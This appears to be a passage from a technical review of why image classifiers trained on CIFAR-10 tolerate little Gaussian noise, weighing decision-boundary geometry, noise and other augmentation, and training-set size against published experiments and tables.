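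With k = 10 and CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, this comes to about one error in 66 million draws. Two thousand draws should then produce an error for almost no images, but they did for 41%. A likely reason is that the attack didn't find the shortest path to the boundary. If the true distance were 0.6 of the attack's length, a flat boundary would produce at least one error in 2,000 draws for more than half of the images. Boundaries that bend towards the image would also make errors more frequent. The table therefore supports the contrast between random and deliberate changes, and its steep rise on CIFAR-10 shows that the predicted error rate depends heavily on a good estimate of the boundary distance.

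An image can be close to a flat decision boundary even though very few directions lead to the boundary within a short distance. In the space of CIFAR-10 images, fewer than one direction in 10¹⁹⁰ reaches a flat boundary within twice the shortest distance, although the region beyond it is half the space. Yu and colleagues call it "almost paradoxical" that natural images are close to a boundary that so few directions reach, and they picture the misclassified regions as small pockets, but a flat boundary has this property without any pockets.

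### What holds for a boundary of any shape

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, gives a bound without assuming that the decision boundary is flat. If a network misclassifies a share μ of an image's noisy copies, with μ below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This bound matches the half-space formula because, for a given error rate, no arrangement of the errors puts the median noisy copy farther from them than a half-space does. With 1% errors at σ = 0.1, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most 0.23 for any network.

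The inequality applies to the noisy copies, not to the clean image. Consider a network that correctly classifies everything within 5.70 of a certain CIFAR-10 image and misclassifies everything beyond. At σ = 0.1, the noisy copies are 5.54 from the clean image, give or take 0.07, so about 1% of them are errors. The typical noisy copy is 0.16 from an error, as the inequality requires, but the clean image is 5.70 from one, about 25 times the distance the half-space formula gives. Conversely, a thin spike of wrong answers could reach almost to the clean image and barely raise the error rate, since the noisy copies land far from it.

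Ford and colleagues compared five CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks with this limit. For each test image, they made 1,000 noisy copies and searched for the misclassified image nearest to each copy. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly changes the picture in the direction that most increases the network's error. The median distances were close to the maximum the inequality allows, so the set of misclassified images around noisy pictures is shaped roughly like a half-space.

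### Testing the half-space model on clean images

For clean images, Ford and colleagues had to rely on experiment alone. They found the σ at which each network mislabelled 1% of an image's noisy copies, and used PGD to look for the error nearest the clean image. If the half-space model is right, the distance to that error should be 2.33 times this σ. They tested networks with ordinary training and with noise augmentation on both datasets, along with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network (one trained on adversarial examples generated during training). Most results were close to the prediction.

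Each plotted point in this test combines 50 images, so the plot shows the overall trend better than how individual images vary around it. PGD may miss the nearest error, so the measured distances can be too long but not too short. Ford and colleagues stopped the search at a distance of 1, so they couldn't check the prediction for images with a σ above 0.43.

Individual images fit the half-space prediction less closely, but it worked well for one CIFAR-10 image. The network misclassified 1.7% of noisy copies of that image at σ = 0.05, which predicts a boundary distance of 0.11, and PGD found an error at 0.12. Ford and colleagues also averaged many of the random errors around this image. Each error was about 2.8 from the image, while their average was 0.33 away and was still misclassified. A half-space would produce this result because averaging cancels the movements parallel to the boundary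 and keeps the shared movement towards it.

For the CIFAR-10 picture that the network sometimes mistook for a frog, the paper gives the model's predicted distance to the nearest error as 0.081. But the stated error rate of 0.21% at σ = 0.04 gives 0.115, while 0.081 would fit an error rate of 2.1%, so one of the figures is probably a misprint. The nearest error found was at 0.159, about 1.4 or 2 times the predicted distance, depending on which figure is right.

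A prediction based on one wrong class can also greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest error of any kind, as a panda photograph from ImageNet shows. At σ = 0.08, the network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle, which would put the poodle boundary at a distance of 0.246 if the boundary were flat. PGD found a poodle error reasonably close to that, at 0.189, but it also found an error at just 0.024, where the network classified the image as an indri (a lemur). A flat boundary that close would turn 38% of the noisy copies into indris. Either the network often misclassifies this picture under noise, or the indri boundary is far from flat.

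Two adversarially trained networks did not fit the model. The CIFAR-10 network deviated most from the line, and its errors were farther from the clean image than its noise tolerance implied. Adversarial training and noise augmentation each increased both noise tolerance and boundary distance, but adversarial training had the larger effect on distance and noise augmentation the larger effect on tolerance.

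The other exception is a network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in greyscale. Adversarial training made it more robust to small deliberate changes but less robust to noise. At σ = 0.3 it classified 78.2% of noisy digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinarily trained network. Ford and colleagues point to earlier evidence that the network applies a threshold to each pixel, turning it effectively black or white. Small changes then affect only pixels near the threshold, while strong noise pushes many pixels past it. This makes the boundary far from flat, so greater robustness to small deliberate changes no longer brings greater robustness to noise.

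Newer measurements on CIFAR-10 don't fit well with a single flat boundary. Paiton and colleagues took 100 test images and searched for the shortest step that changed the label, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for 50 directions. If the boundary were flat, only the first direction would reach it, because every direction at right angles to the shortest path would run parallel to the boundary. But changes of length 0.25 cut the ordinary network's accuracy from 95% to 2% in the first direction and to 10% in the tenth.

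The half-space formula can still be roughly right when there are many boundaries. Suppose there were 50 flat boundaries in perpendicular directions, all equally far away. To produce 1% errors in total, each would have to contribute 0.02%, which corresponds to a distance of 3.54σ. The formula would predict 2.33σ, which is too small by a factor of only 1.5. For the frog picture, too, the nearest error was farther away than predicted.

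Paiton and colleagues say that Yu and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to sharp protrusions in the decision boundary, and they see their own result as evidence against that account. The result does count against narrow spikes or pockets, but it is consistent with the claim that random noise rarely reaches the errors, since 50 directions are under 2% of the 3,072 available.

Their distances also allow a rough check on Yu and colleagues' σ = 0.01. A change of length 0.1 in the worst direction reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 51%, so about half of the images are more than 0.1 from the boundary. By the half-space formula, an image at exactly 0.1 would reach 1% errors at σ = 0.043, more than four times Yu and colleagues' limit for their VGG-19. The adversarially trained network also learned from CIFAR-10 but kept 65% accuracy at a length of 0.5, so boundary distance, like noise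 tolerance, does not depend on the dataset alone.

### Are CIFAR-10 images farther from the boundary?

Yu and colleagues claim that CIFAR-10 images are "comparatively farther from the decision boundary" because they have fewer dimensions. They cite theoretical work to support this, including *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) by Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi.

That paper starts from a generative model, a function that turns a list of d random numbers into a picture. If the function is smooth, so that a small change in the numbers makes only a small change in the picture, every classifier has errors near most pictures. Let L be the most that the picture can change per unit of change in the numbers. If no class covers more than half of the pictures, more than 80% of them are within 2L of a different label. When L is fixed, a typical picture's distance from an all-black one grows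 as √d, so 2L becomes a smaller fraction of that distance as d increases.

The d in this theorem is the number of random inputs, not the number of pixels. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi used 100 inputs for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Enlarging every CIFAR-10 picture to 224×224 pixels would multiply the pixel count by 49 and leave d at 100. ImageNet may well require more inputs because its images are more varied, not because they are larger, but the paper has no ImageNet experiment to support this.

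The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the boundary distance, and the distances measured in real networks are far below it. For CIFAR-10, the limit for the most vulnerable quarter of the pictures is 10% of a typical picture's length. The measured distance for two ordinarily trained networks was about 0.02%, although this probably understates the distance for real photographs, because the method relies on generated pictures. A typical CIFAR-10 photograph has a length of about 30, so Paiton and colleagues' distance of 0.1 is 0.3% of that length, or 30 times below the limit. So a lower limit for ImageNet would not imply that its pictures are closer to a boundary.

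The paper's results suggest that dimension is not the main influence. SVHN and CIFAR-10 images both have 32×32 pixels, and both generative models had 100 inputs, but the measured distances, relative to image norm, were 17 to 70 times larger on SVHN, depending on the networks compared. The number of classes also has a small effect in the theory. Going from 10 to 1,000 equally common classes lowers the limit on the average distance, measured in the space of random inputs, by about a quarter.

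Whether CIFAR-10 images are farther from the decision boundary depends on what the distance is compared with. The table applies the half-space formula to Yu and colleagues' two noise levels, assuming that "tolerated" means 1% errors on both datasets and that the images are equally bright.

| Boundary distance | CIFAR-10 (σ = 0.01) | ImageNet (σ = 0.1) | Farther away |
|---|---|---|---|
| as a length | 0.023 | 0.23 | ImageNet, 10 times |
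| as a share of the picture's length | 0.08% | 0.11% | ImageNet, 1.4 times |
| as a share of the tolerated noise's length | 4.2% | 0.6% | CIFAR-10, 7 times |

Only the last comparison favours CIFAR-10, and it would for any network with a flat boundary, because the ratio is always 2.33/√d. The middle row is closest to the quantity in the theorem, and it depends on the size of the tolerance gap. If the gap is a factor of two, as the accuracy figures from other CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks suggested, CIFAR-10 pictures are 3.5 times farther from the boundary relative to their length, but still closer in absolute terms.

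Tabacof and Valle's comparison of MNIST and ImageNet classifiers depends on how the adversarial change is measured. The changes had a standard deviation of 23 per pixel for a convolutional network on MNIST and 1.9 for OverFeat on ImageNet, and they concluded that the MNIST classifiers were more resilient. But an MNIST image has 784 values and an OverFeat input has 146,523, so the total length of the change was almost the same, about 2.5 on MNIST and 2.9 on ImageNet.

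If decision boundaries are roughly flat, a network that tolerates a tenth of the noise has a boundary a tenth as far away, so Yu and colleagues' claim conflicts with their own noise levels when distance is measured in absolute terms. CIFAR-10 images could be both farther from the boundary and less tolerant of noise only if the boundary curved around them, as it does in the example of the network that fails everywhere beyond 5.70. Ford and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network showed no sign of such curvature, since its errors were about as close to the clean images as expected from its noise tolerance and a flat boundary.

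## Experiments that change the augmentation

A training set of clean photographs contains almost nothing that resembles a noisy one. Noise raises the average squared difference between neighbouring pixel values by 2σ², because each of the two pixels contributes σ². A CIFAR-10 image has about 3,000 pairs of horizontal neighbours, counting each colour separately, so the random variation mostly averages out and the increase is nearly the same in every noisy copy. Noise also removes the smooth areas, such as sky or road, that clean photographs often have. This is why a threshold on Song and colleagues' PixelCNN score separated clean from noisy images almost perfectly, even when the noise was as weak as σ = 0.019.

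Training changes a network only in ways that reduce its error on the training images. If those images are all clean, labeling noisy images correctly does not lower the training error. Noise augmentation adds noisy images to the training set, so mistakes on them count toward that error.

### Recomputing batch-normalisation statistics

Some of the accuracy lost to noise can be recovered without retraining. Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which keep the network's internal values on a steady scale by subtracting a mean from each channel (the output of one filter) and dividing by a standard deviation. During training, these layers compute both statistics from the current batch of images. Afterwards, they use stored statistics estimated from the training set. Noise changes the mean and spread of the channels, so the stored statistics no longer fit and later layers receive values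 on the wrong scale.

*Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) proposes re-estimating the batch normalization mean and standard deviation from unlabelled corrupted images and blending them with the stored values. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) also reports that updating these statistics makes networks significantly more robust without retraining.

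The adjusted network has the same training images, augmentation and learned filters as before, so part of its earlier fragility came from a few outdated numbers rather than from too little augmentation or diversity in the training images. The method needs a batch of test images with similar corruption, so it helps little with one noisy photograph among many clean ones.

### Training on noisy images

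Ford and colleagues trained Wide ResNets, which have more channels per layer than standard ResNets, on CIFAR-10 at six noise levels. They also augmented the training images with flips, shifts and crops, and tested each network at the noise level it was trained on.

| σ | Accuracy on noisy training images | Accuracy on noisy test images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00625 | 100% | 96.0% |
| 0.0125 | 100% | 95.5% |
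| 0.025 | 100% | 94.8% |
| 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% |
| 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% |
| 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% |

The ordinary version of this network scores 95% on clean images. The version trained with noise augmentation also scores 95% at σ = 0.0125, slightly above the limit Yu and colleagues gave for their VGG-19, and it still scores 90% at more than seven times that limit.

At σ = 0.15, accuracy is 22 points higher on training images than on test images. Each training image received fresh noise every time it was used, so the network can't have memorised particular noisy pictures. It learned to recognise the 50,000 training photographs through the noise, but much of that ability didn't carry over to new photographs. On ImageNet, noise didn't widen the gap. Ford and colleagues' Inception v3 scored 91.5% on clean training images and 75.9% on clean test images, a gap of 16 points. After training with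 σ up to 0.4, it scored 78.3% on noisy training images and 65.2% on noisy test images, a gap of 13. This suggests that the number of training images limits noise augmentation on CIFAR-10, and experiments with extra images can test this directly.

Noise augmentation reduced Inception v3's accuracy on clean images from 75.9% to 75.5% with σ up to 0.1, 74.2% with σ up to 0.4 and 72.4% with σ up to 0.8. It changed accuracy much more on some other corruptions. For the table, Ford and colleagues applied the corruptions in memory, which avoids JPEG compression, and averaged the results over five severities.

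| Corruption of ImageNet images | Ordinary training | Noise augmentation, σ up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Impulse noise (random extreme pixels) | 38.0% | 66.4% |
| Glass blur | 26.4% | 39.4% |
| Pixelation | 42.8% | 51.8% |
| Defocus blur | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Reduced contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |

The losses on fog and contrast grow with severity. At the strongest fog, accuracy fell from 51.0% to 39.6%. The losses are larger on CIFAR-10, where training with σ up to 0.1 cut accuracy at the lowest contrast from 86% to 19%. That training still raised average accuracy on the CIFAR-10-C corruptions other than Gaussian noise from 76.3% to 81.2%. With σ up to 0.4, the average was 74.7%, below the ordinary network's, so strong noise augmentation can lower overall accuracy on these corruptions when the images are small.

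Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, adding noise to half of each batch. They tried several values of σ, and about 0.5 gave the best average accuracy over all the ImageNet-C corruptions. That average rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while clean accuracy barely changed, from 76.1% to 75.9%. On the 12 corruptions that aren't noise, the average rose from 42.3% to 47.1%.

They also trained a network with σ drawn from the five values that ImageNet-C uses. It scored 67% on Gaussian noise, compared with 58% for the network trained at σ = 0.5, partly because it had trained on the exact noise levels in the test. It did worse than that network on the other corruptions, scoring 45.2%.

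After training at σ = 0.5, the median length of noise at which the network first misclassified an image rose from 39.0 to 74.8. That is surprisingly short, since noise at σ = 0.5 has a length of about 135 after clipping. A likely reason is that the network trained only on clean images and very noisy ones. Because the measure uses the first error, a mistake at intermediate strength counts even if the network would classify the image correctly at σ = 0.5.

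Rusak and colleagues then replaced the Gaussian noise with noise from a small second network, which learned during training to produce the per-pixel noise that fooled the classifier most. This raised the median length to 136.7, three and a half times that of the ordinary network, again with almost no loss of clean accuracy (76.0%). They regularly restarted the noise network and kept reusing its earlier versions, which exposed the classifier to many different noise distributions. Without that reuse, accuracy on ImageNet-C fell by about two points.

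### Does noise augmentation help with other corruptions?

Rusak and colleagues describe the transfer from Gaussian noise to other corruptions as surprisingly good in their own experiments but very weak in those of Ford and colleagues. They also trained an Inception v3 to compare the two recipes. The table averages each group's published accuracies on the ImageNet-C files, with noise augmentation at σ = 0.4. Ford and colleagues used this value as a maximum, while Rusak and colleagues kept σ fixed at it.

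| Inception v3 | Three noise corruptions | Twelve other corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues, ordinary | 35.2% | 39.4% |
| Ford and colleagues, noise augmentation | 38.9% | 43.4% |
| Rusak and colleagues, ordinary | 40.3% | 42.0% |
| Rusak and colleagues, noise augmentation | 59.9% | 46.9% |

On the twelve corruptions that aren't noise, the two groups' gains are 4.0 and 4.9 points, so their results on transfer are similar. Nearly all of the difference comes from the noise corruptions, where the gain was 4 points for Ford and colleagues and 20 for Rusak and colleagues. Ford and colleagues' gain was small because the published files are JPEG-compressed.

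Three differences from Ford and colleagues' training could explain why Rusak and colleagues' network coped with compressed noise. Rusak and colleagues started from a trained network instead of from scratch, left half of each batch clean instead of adding noise to every image, and used one fixed σ instead of a range. They report that starting from scratch gave worse results for ResNet-50, which suggests that the first difference matters, but they didn't vary the three separately.

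The compressed files also understate the harm on fog and contrast. Ford and colleagues' two networks score almost the same on the compressed fog images, 52.4% with ordinary training and 52.3% with noise augmentation. The ordinary network was six points ahead when the images were kept in memory, so compression removed most of its lead. Rusak and colleagues tested only on the compressed files, where their ResNet-50 fell from 46% to 44% on fog and stayed at 39% on contrast. Their recipe may do less harm than Ford and colleagues', but these figures aren't enough to establish that.

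Newer work finds that how well robustness transfers between corruptions depends on how similar they are. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) added noise after the second layer of a small convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, froze the layers up to that point and retrained the rest. Independent noise of equal strength in every unit raised accuracy on images with Gaussian noise only from 59% to 62%, and did nothing for motion blur. Noise shaped to match how a particular corruption disturbs that layer raised accuracy to 82% for Gaussian noise and from 30% to 64% for motion blur, but the benefit was mostly limited to the corruption it was shaped for. It transferred best between Gaussian and impulse noise.

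### Augmentation without added noise

None of these experiments compares networks trained with and without flips and crops, the most common augmentations, because the baselines already include them. The baselines still do badly on noisy images, so these augmentations aren't enough to make a network tolerant of noise. In *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis, 2021), a ResNet-18 trained with crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes scored 94.3% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 48.1% on the Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C.

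Richer augmentation helps much more, even without noise. AugMix applies several random chains of operations to an image, such as rotation, shearing and reducing the number of brightness levels, and blends the results. It also penalises the network if its predictions for the original and altered copies differ. AugMax chooses the blend that the network classifies worst. DeepAugment passes images through another network whose internals are randomly disturbed, which distorts the images in less predictable ways. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis compared all three with noise augmentation on the same ResNet-18. Tiny-ImageNet, in the last column, has 100,000 training images of 64×64 pixels.

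| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | Tiny-ImageNet, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops, flips, rotations, colour changes | 94.3% | 48.1% | 22.0% |
| AugMax | 94.1% | 75.3% | 27.6% |
| AugMix | 94.9% | 80.2% | 28.8% |
| DeepAugment | 93.0% | 87.1% | 25.3% |
| Noise | 91.6% | 90.1% | 38.0% |
| Noise with consistency penalty | 93.6% | 91.1% | 39.9% |

On CIFAR-10, AugMix reduced the accuracy lost to noise from 46 points to 15, and clean accuracy rose slightly. This is the best evidence that a lack of augmentation in the broad sense can make a CIFAR-10 network fragile. The effect was small on Tiny-ImageNet, where the baseline lost 37 points to noise and the AugMix network lost 32. Noise augmentation reduced the drop to 13 points.

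AugMix changes both the images and the training objective, so its gain may not come from the images alone. The last two rows show the effect of adding a consistency penalty to noise augmentation. The penalty raised accuracy by one point on noisy CIFAR-10 images and by two on clean ones, so its main benefit was to recover most of the accuracy on clean images that noise augmentation had lost.

For small noise, Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis work out what this penalty does. It measures the difference between the class probabilities for a clean image and a noisy copy by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. For a small change δ to the image, the divergence is about ½δᵀGδ, where the matrix G describes how sensitive the probabilities are to changes in each direction. Averaging over Gaussian noise gives (σ²/2)Tr(G), where the trace Tr(G) adds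 up the sensitivity over all directions. They drew σ evenly between 0 and a maximum σ_max, so σ² averages σ_max²/3 and the penalty becomes

(σ_max²/6) Tr(G).

The penalty therefore makes the network's output flatter around each training image, equally in all directions. The CIFAR-10 experiments used σ_max = 0.2, which gives the noise a length of 11, so the approximation describes the training only roughly.

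Rusak and colleagues compared ResNet-50s trained in several ways on full-size ImageNet pictures, using the published ImageNet-C files as the test. "Restyled pictures" are training images repainted in the textures of random artworks. Patch Gaussian adds noise to one square of each image.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean | Gaussian noise | Twelve corruptions other than noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 29% | 42.3% |
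| Restyled pictures added | 74.6% | 41% | 46.6% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 41% | 50.4% |
| Patch Gaussian | 76.0% | 45% | 43.7% |
| Noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 58% | 47.1% |
| Noise, five levels | 76.1% | 67% | 45.2% |

AugMix gained 12 points on noise, less than half the gain from training with noise at σ = 0.5, but it was the best of these methods on everything else. Training on restyled pictures also gained 12 points on noise. These pictures contain no added noise, but they make texture an unreliable clue to the class, so the network has to rely more on shape.

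AutoAugment is a set of colour and geometric changes chosen by an automatic search to raise accuracy on clean images. In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50 with AutoAugment, leaving out the contrast changes that also appear in the benchmark. Their averages imply that this network made about 23% fewer errors on the three noise corruptions than one trained with only flips and crops. They also trained it for twice as long, which may explain some of the gain. Adding noise with σ up to 0.1 to whole images during training cut the errors by 38% with the shorter training.

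Cutout, which replaces a random square of each picture with a uniform colour, didn't reliably reduce errors on corrupted images. It raised a Wide ResNet's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.2% to 96.8%, but also raised the network's errors on corrupted images by 27%. With a slightly larger square, the errors didn't change, and with another network they fell by 5% to 9%. On ImageNet, Cutout changed a ResNet-50's errors under Gaussian noise by less than 2%.

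The gains from AugMix and AutoAugment don't seem to come from regularisation in general (keeping a network from fitting its training data too closely). Lopes and colleagues tried two other regularisers on ResNet-50, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and label smoothing (training towards less than full certainty). Both slightly raised the error rate on corrupted images, although label smoothing improved accuracy on clean ones.

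### Fine detail and the cost of ignoring it

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains the mixed effects of augmentation in terms of spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Broad waves (low frequencies) carry the overall layout and shading, while narrow ones (high frequencies) carry edges, fur and other fine detail. Most of a natural photograph's strength is in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it obscures the fine detail first and leaves the broad shapes visible. Fog and reduced contrast mainly change the low frequencies.

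Fine detail helps networks classify clean images. Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on images filtered to keep only the high frequencies. The filtered images were nearly invisible to people, yet the networks classified more than half of them correctly. Ordinary training gives a network no reason to ignore this detail, even though slight noise can ruin it.

They added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 test images, always with an L2 norm of 4, to see which frequencies matter to a trained network. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The network trained with noise augmentation was far less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the lowest. When they added random noise with an L2 norm of 8, confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of the noise-augmented one.

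Those tests compare trained networks, which could differ in other ways. Yin and colleagues therefore also filtered high frequencies out of a network's input. With the filter, the network did better on noise and blur and worse on fog and contrast, as networks trained with noise augmentation do. This is good evidence that relying less on fine detail is enough to cause both the gains and the losses.

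The advantage of larger images depends on the network averaging neighbouring pixels, which removes high frequencies. Yin and colleagues' ordinary ImageNet network, like the CIFAR-10 one, was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Noise augmentation made the networks average neighbouring pixels.

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to a square of each training image, was meant to make networks less fragile while still letting them use fine detail. Part of each image usually stays clean, so the network can learn from the detail there, while the noisy square discourages it from relying on detail alone. Lopes and colleagues tested this by removing low frequencies from CIFAR-10 images, leaving the fine detail. The network trained with Patch Gaussian classified these images about as well as an ordinary network, while the one trained with whole-image noise did worse.

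Patch Gaussian also avoided most of the usual drawbacks of training with noise. It raised a Wide ResNet's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.2% to 96.6%, whereas whole-image noise lowered it to 94.1%. With corruptions applied in memory, a ResNet-50 trained with Patch Gaussian made 42% fewer errors than the baseline on Gaussian noise and 2% fewer on fog. Whole-image noise led to 7% more errors than the baseline on fog.

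That comparison favours Patch Gaussian, because the two methods used different noise levels. Lopes and colleagues chose settings that kept clean accuracy above a minimum wherever possible, which left whole-image noise with σ up to 0.1 and Patch Gaussian with σ up to 1.0. Rusak and colleagues' tuned whole-image noise beats Patch Gaussian by at least 13 points on noisy images, with the same clean accuracy. The comparison is fairer in object detection, where a network locates objects as well as naming them, because both methods used σ up to 1.0. At σ = 0.25, both reached an average precision of 26.1%, compared with 11.6% for the baseline. On clean images, Patch Gaussian scored 34.2%, whole-image noise 29.3% and the baseline 33.2%.

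Combining augmentations is another way to limit the drawbacks. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis suggest that AugMix mostly prepares a network for low-frequency changes, while noise training mostly prepares it for high-frequency ones. They trained a wider ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in three ways: with AugMix, with noise and the consistency penalty, and with both.

| Training | Clean | Noise corruptions | All corruptions |
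|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 62.0% | 78.9% |
| AugMix | 95.5% | 85.7% | 90.0% |
| Noise with consistency penalty | 94.3% | 91.8% | 87.7% |
| Both | 95.9% | 92.7% | 92.1% |

The averages exclude Gaussian noise because two of the networks trained on it. The combination was best in every column, including accuracy on clean pictures, so a network can tolerate noise without losing that accuracy.

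Frequency doesn't fully predict how training transfers. Yin and colleagues made random noise with the same strength as fog at each frequency, and report that their account didn't correctly predict transfer in this case. Fog lightens a picture smoothly, and random noise with the same frequencies needn't look like it. AugMix is also hard to explain with a simple version of the account, since it greatly improved noise tolerance on CIFAR-10 without adding noise. One of its operations reduces the number of brightness levels, which introduces small errors at each pixel and might have a similar effect to adding noise, but these experiments didn't test AugMix's operations one by one.

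### How many noisy images a network needs

CIFAR-10's small size could itself be an obstacle if noise tolerance required a great many noisy examples. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) varied the share of noisy training images from 0% to 100%. They trained a ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, with noise of σ = 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, and repeated each training run ten times. They then tested each network on images that all had noise of the same strength as in its training.

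Making 5% to 10% of the training images noisy produced most of the improvement (5% is only 2,250 images), and larger shares added little. The pattern was similar for salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. At the strongest setting of that noise, accuracy on noisy images rose from about 25% with no noisy training images to about 91% when they made up 10% to 20% of the training set.

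Clean accuracy stayed fairly stable for networks trained at σ = 0.1 but fell for those trained at σ = 0.3 and 0.5, particularly when many of the training images were noisy. A small share of noisy images therefore gives most of the tolerance with little loss of clean accuracy, which fits Rusak and colleagues' good results with half of each batch clean. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues didn't test their networks at other noise levels, so it isn't clear that so few noisy images would be enough for a network that has to handle a range of σ.

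Their result also shows that a network can learn to deal with noise from a couple of thousand noisy images, so CIFAR-10 is large enough for that. But when Ford and colleagues added noise to all 50,000 training pictures, the network still scored 22 points lower on test images than on training images. Recognising a picture that has lost most of its detail seems to require training on more pictures, rather than on more noise.

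### What missing augmentation can explain

Yu and colleagues' phrase "lack of data augmentation" is most clearly right about noise augmentation. A CIFAR-10 network trained without it tolerates much less noise than the dataset allows, and adding it raises the usable σ well beyond 0.01. But a lack of noise augmentation can't explain why their ImageNet network tolerated ten times as much noise as their CIFAR-10 network, because both networks lacked it. The ImageNet network was a ready-made ResNet-101 from PyTorch, whose standard training recipe for these networks uses random crops and flips but no noise.

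AugMix and similar methods, which train on varied alterations of clean pictures, can make a CIFAR-10 network much more tolerant of noise. But PyTorch's recipe didn't include them either, so they don't explain its results.

That leaves crops and flips, which the ResNet-101 had and the VGG-19 may have lacked. Networks trained with them still lose about half of their accuracy on CIFAR-10-C's Gaussian noise, so crops and flips are not enough for strong noise. They could matter more at σ = 0.01, where a network needs only a little tolerance. PyTorch's crops also vary the size of the objects, unlike the small shifts usual on CIFAR-10, and this may add some tolerance. Differences in augmentation would explain little of the tenfold gap unless a VGG-19 trained with crops and flips proved far more tolerant than one trained without them.

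## Experiments that change the size and diversity of the training data

The other half of Yu and colleagues' explanation is the "poor diversity of training samples" in CIFAR-10. A training set that looks more diverse than CIFAR-10 usually has more images as well as more varied ones, and some of them may already be noisy, so the network would train on noise that nobody added.

Training on more images, more varied images or noisy images could each raise a classifier's noise tolerance. If the number of images matters, more photographs of the same ten classes would help. If variety matters, photographs of other things would help too. If exposure to noise matters, noise augmentation would help using only the images already in the training set.

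### What would separate the three explanations

A clean test would start from one large pool of labelled 32×32 images and train the same network on different selections from it.

| Explanation | What the experiment changes | What it keeps the same |
|---|---|---|
| Number | how many images of each kind the set has | variety, share of noisy images |
| Variety | how many kinds of content and sources the set covers | number, share of noisy images |
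| Exposure | whether the noisy images stay in the set | number, variety |

Augmentation and resolution would also have to stay the same. Training length needs its own control, because a larger set usually takes more steps to learn. Every network would then get the same fine-tuning on CIFAR-10's ten classes and be tested on images with Gaussian noise at several values of σ. The experiments below each meet some of these conditions. Several measure average accuracy over many corruptions, or resistance to attack, instead of tolerance to Gaussian noise.

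### Larger pretraining sets

Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, varied the number of training images and the length of training separately. They pretrained a ResNet-101, three times as wide as usual, on subsets of ImageNet-21k, the full ImageNet collection of about 13 million images in some 21,000 classes. The subsets had 1.28, 2.6, 5.2, 9 and 13 million images, and training ran for between 113,000 and 1.1 million steps. They then fine-tuned all the networks in the same way on the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes.

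Errors on most tests were 20% to 30% lower with the largest training set and longest training than with the smallest set and shortest training. The tests included ImageNet-C, new photographs of ImageNet's classes, and video frames, where the gains were smallest. Longer training alone didn't produce these gains. With fewer than the full 13 million images, the longest training gave lower accuracy than training for 457,000 steps, probably because the network had begun to overfit.

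If the subsets were drawn at random, even the smallest had about 60 images per class on average, so the variety of content changed much less than the number of images. The comparison would then be fairly good evidence for the effect of the number of images, but it includes only one ImageNet-C score for all corruptions, with no separate figure for Gaussian noise. Djolonga and colleagues also pasted objects onto backgrounds at different sizes, positions and angles, and found that more pretraining made accuracy more even across all three. This may explain the gains on new photographs, but it has no obvious connection to noise.

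In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) compared networks of the same design pretrained on ordinary ImageNet, ImageNet-21k or JFT-300M, a Google dataset of 300 million images. They then fine-tuned all the networks on ordinary ImageNet. The "corrupted" column averages results over 19 kinds of corruption at five severities. Four of the 19 are kinds of noise, including Gaussian noise.

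| Network | Pretraining images | Clean | Corrupted | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 76.8% | 46.1% | 30.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 12.8 million | 80.1% | 53.0% | 27.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 300 million | 79.0% | 51.3% | 27.7 |
| ResNet-101, triple width | 1.3 million | 80.3% | 53.4% | 26.9 |
| ResNet-101, triple width | 12.8 million | 84.5% | 63.1% | 21.4 |
| ResNet-101, triple width | 300 million | 86.3% | 69.2% | 17.1 |
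| Large vision transformer | 1.3 million | 76.5% | 49.3% | 27.2 |
| Large vision transformer | 12.8 million | 85.1% | 70.0% | 15.1 |
| Large vision transformer | 300 million | 87.1% | 76.1% | 11.0 |

The transformer gained 27 points on corrupted images, more than twice its gain on clean ones. The ResNet-50 gained 7 points from the first tenfold increase and then lost almost 2, so a small network may be unable to use so many images.

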